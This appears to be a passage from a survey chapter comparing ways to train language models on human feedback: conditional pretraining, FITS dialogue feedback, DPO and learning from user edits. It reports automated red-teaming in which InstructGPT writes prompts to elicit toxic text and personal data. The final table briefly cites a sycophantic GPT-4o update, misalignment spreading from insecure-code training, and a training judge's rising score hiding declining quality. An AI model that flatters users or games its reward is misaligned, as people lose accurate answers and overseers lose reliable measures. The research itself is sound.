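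Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced it to 0.0011. Conditional training was also the only method that gave one of the best available trade-offs between clean text and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering produced the cleanest code but, by this measure, lost more ability than any other method on code and personal data. But on a test of programming problems with 100 attempts at each, filtering was the only feedback method that matched ordinary training.

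The two weighted regressions reduced unwanted text only slightly, and the models trained with them lost a good deal of ability. The reduction may have been small partly because the weights varied so little. On the toxicity task, every score lies between −1 and 0, and the team used $\beta=1$, so the weights in reward-weighted regression range only from 0.37 to 1. A sentence the classifier rated as certainly toxic still counted more than a third as much as a clean one. The models may have lost ability because the regressions used batches of 1,024 on this task, compared with 64 for the other methods, and so made a sixteenth as many updates. The team chose these settings after comparing alternatives, but the result is weak evidence against weighting in general.

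Next, the researchers had InstructGPT write prompts meant to elicit the unwanted text. In each of ten rounds, it saw some of the most successful prompts so far and wrote 20 more. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method against toxic prompts and the least robust against prompts for personal data. The worst toxic prompt InstructGPT found got responses with an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional one and 0.008 from the unlikelihood one. But the unlikelihood model was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, so some of its safety may reflect a loss of fluency. None of the methods made a model immune, and the attacks were still improving after ten rounds.

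The team also tested whether they could delay using feedback until late in training. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and used conditional training for the rest.

| Tokens with feedback | Personal data score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 330 million or so | 0.0023 |

One sentence in the paper gives the last run 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a mistake, since the set-up gives 300 million and the figures 330 million. The model trained with feedback throughout was also harder to attack. It took ten rounds of attacks to raise its score to the level that a model with late feedback reached after one.

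This comparison changes the amount of feedback as well as its timing. The late runs also had to learn two new tags, which made the models noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run. The researchers tried late reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pretraining with feedback beats well-tuned RLHF.

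Its other limits are the small models and the automatic scores. The same programs supplied the scores for training and for evaluation, so their mistakes would have gone unnoticed. Results from larger models offer some support. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's much larger PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Maini and colleagues, whose models had 1.7 billion weights, also found that tags worked much better in pretraining than when they first appeared in fine-tuning. Neither project repeated the full comparison of five objectives at a larger scale.

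### Different feedback on the same conversations

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several forms of feedback on the same chatbot replies and trained models on each form. Crowdworkers asked chatbots with internet search for help with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they explained the problem in their own words and said whether the chatbot needed a better search query, better use of the search results or some other change. They then wrote a better query, selected the relevant search result or wrote a better reply.

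The resulting collection, FITS, has over 14,000 conversations. The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers judged good when they talked to the trained chatbots. BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR each have about three billion weights.

| Feedback | Method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | Fine-tuning on the comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
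| Better replies | Fine-tuning on the replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Better queries and search results | Fine-tuning each part of the system | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good or bad | Picking the best of several replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad | Fine-tuning on the picked replies | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Good or bad | DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Good or bad, plus corrections to each part | DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

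DIRECTOR adds a second output layer that estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply, and combines this estimate with the usual probability. It did better than the other methods that used only good-or-bad labels, but adding corrections helped much more. The best form of feedback depended on the model. Better replies were more useful than good-or-bad labels for BlenderBot 2, but for SeeKeR the labels were more useful when combined with DIRECTOR.

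SeeKeR's design helps explain why corrections to each part of the system worked better for it than for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR writes out the relevant information before writing its reply, so the search results that people selected could train that first step directly. BlenderBot 2 has no such step. With these corrections, its share of replies with a bad search query fell from 12.1% to 8.4%, but the share with badly used search results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. Both kinds of error became less common in SeeKeR.

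More good replies didn't always lead to higher user ratings. BlenderBot 2's average rating for whole conversations was 3.09 out of 5 before training. None of the three methods that used only good-or-bad labels raised it, and fine-tuning on the picked replies lowered it to 2.83. A reward model that scores one reply at a time may not capture what makes a conversation useful.

The comparison also used different amounts of each kind of feedback. The first round of training data contained 38,523 good-or-bad labels, 6,601 better replies and 12,054 corrections to queries or search results. These differences may matter less than they appear to, though. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot 2 on better replies from FITS, using 50% of the replies instead of 5% lowered perplexity on new topics only from 8.5 to 8.3 and slightly reduced overlap with human replies.

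Comments gave less consistent results. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning BlenderBot 2 on all the comments raised its overlap with human-written replies on new topics from 15.3 to 16.8. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the overlap fell when they used comments from a fifth of the data. Xu and colleagues had marked comments to distinguish them from ordinary replies, which may have helped.

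Feedback on small models can apparently help large ones. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights, trained partly on these corrections and gave good replies 64.8% of the time. OPT, the language model it was built on, did so 43.0% of the time with a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other conversations, so the improvement can't all be due to FITS. The crowdworkers gave feedback after every reply because it was their job, but ordinary users would rarely do so.

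### Training on preferred answers

The simplest way to use people's choices between two answers is to fine-tune on the preferred answers and ignore the rest. Rafailov and colleagues compared this with DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, fine-tuning on the preferred answers didn't significantly improve a model that had already learned from human-written summaries, but DPO clearly did. In dialogue, DPO was the only method that beat the dataset's preferred answers without a lot of extra computation. Generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward did about as well as DPO, but would be far too slow for everyday use.

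The refund example suggests why preferred answers can be poor training examples. Suppose the assistant writes two answers to each customer, and a reviewer picks a "30" if there is one and otherwise picks at random. Each answer has a 0.20 chance of being "30", so the chance that at least one of the two is "30" is $1-0.8^2$, or 0.36. Fine-tuning on the picked answers would raise the probability of "30" only to 0.36, because most of the picked answers are still wrong. DPO also uses the rejected answers, so it can raise the probability well above 0.36.

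Another experiment trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, using a classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. The comparison also included a method called unlikelihood, which the researchers left out of the summary and dialogue experiments. One of its summaries in the appendix begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" over and over.

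This failure is weak evidence about the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues proposed, because Rafailov and colleagues used a different loss. They minimised the log-probability of the rejected answer, which is gradient ascent, so the gradient didn't shrink as the answer became less likely.

DPO also did better than PPO on a type of text not used in training. When models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

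### One edit used in three ways

When an employee changes "60" to "30" in a draft, the final version can serve as an example to imitate, or as the winner in a comparison with the draft. The size of the edit can also serve as a negative reward. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared these three uses in theory and tested the first two.

Their theory assumes that people are more likely to change a worse answer into a better one than the reverse. It also assumes that, whatever the draft, a person turns it into the best answer with at least some probability $\gamma$. Each round of editing then brings the answers closer to the ideal policy $p^*$:

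$$\text{distance after editing}\le(1-\gamma)\times\text{distance before}$$

Fine-tuning on the edited drafts trains the assistant to imitate answers after one round of editing, so it can retain any errors people left in. Suppose employees correct half of the wrong refund deadlines. The correct "30" then appears in 60% of the edited drafts, which is the 20% that were already right plus half of the remaining 80%. Collecting more edits of the original assistant's drafts wouldn't take the assistant past 0.60. To reach 0.80 in the next round, the shop would have to collect edits of the improved assistant's drafts.

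Comparisons don't have this limit. In every changed draft, "30" is preferred to a wrong deadline, and an unchanged draft has no effect on the DPO loss because both answers are the same. In the theory, DPO can get as close to $p^*$ as the developer wants, provided the data cover enough different answers. Learning from costs suits cases where a simple function predicts how much people will edit and the original model already gives good answers fairly often. Misra and colleagues didn't test this third method because it was difficult to implement.

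The experiments used adapted versions of the summary and email tasks from PRELUDE. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 with 32 billion weights acted as the user. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy all of its hidden preferences, such as bullet points and a formal tone, while a partial user dealt with only some of them at a time. Training used 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, and the thorough user then edited 200 new drafts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

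| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning worked much better on summaries when the training edits were thorough. For emails, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. DPO did best or joint best on emails, but after training on thorough edits of summaries, its summaries needed more editing than the untrained model's. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, but the team cut off long repetitions before measuring the edits.

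Adding the fine-tuning loss to DPO gave the best results on summaries by a wide margin. Razin and colleagues had found that the same addition can stop preferred answers from becoming less likely, which might explain this result. But training with the combined loss on partial edits of emails barely improved on the untrained model.

The method in the last row of the table chooses among the three trained models while people are using the system. A program tries all three and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. The team recommends this method because its largest gap from the best method was 0.159, smaller than any other method's. The combined loss had a largest gap of 0.161, which is no worse within the margin of error. The general pattern held when Llama 3.3 acted as the user during testing, but no people took part, and real users may not edit as consistently as a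 language model does.

### Data, loss and weights compared

None of these experiments tests whether restricting the weights would work better than changing the data or the loss. The closest are tests of model editing, in which well-run fine-tuning corrected facts more reliably than specialised editing methods did. On AxBench, fine-tuning also controlled text better than steering did, but prompting worked better than either.

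The table compares the three kinds of update and gives a result for each entry. The results come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable.

| | Dataset update | Loss update | Parameter-space update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback needed** | Good answers, or scores for existing text. Solaiman and Dennison changed GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects with 80 examples. | Comparisons, rewards or marks on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues improved mathematics by training only on wrong solutions. | A subject and its right answer for a fact edit. Adapters can use other feedback, and Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers with right-or-wrong rewards. |
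| **Cost** | Low for automatic screening. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. | Higher with fresh answers. Lanchantin and colleagues needed them to raise DPO's win rate in chat from 53.2% to 83.1%. | Low for each edit. MEMIT makes 10,000 edits in about nine hours. |
| **Precision** | Better with smaller units. Rathi and Radford lost less knowledge of biology by removing medical tokens than by removing documents. | Better with detailed feedback. Kara and Ersoy's critiques concentrated the penalties near the error. | Good for a single fact. ROME lowered specificity only from 78.1% to 75.4%. |
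| **Side effects** | Narrow examples can have broad effects. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave dangerous medical advice. | Wanted answers can become rarer. Razin and colleagues saw a model's refusals fall from 74.4% to 33.4% after training meant to increase them. | Damage can build up. Suresh and Hariharan found that long sequences of edits made models worse at refusing unsafe requests. |
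| **Reversibility** | Incomplete with more training. Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger misaligned answers after 10,000 good examples. | Simplest by returning to an earlier model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. | Partly possible without more training. Shuttleworth and colleagues cut forgetting by a third by weakening one direction in each matrix. |
| **Ease of inspection** | People can read the examples but may miss risky ones. *Persona Vectors* found some that a language model had failed to flag. | A rising score can hide a decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had peaked. | Hard to judge from the weights alone. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found that the best layer to edit differed greatly between two models of similar size. |
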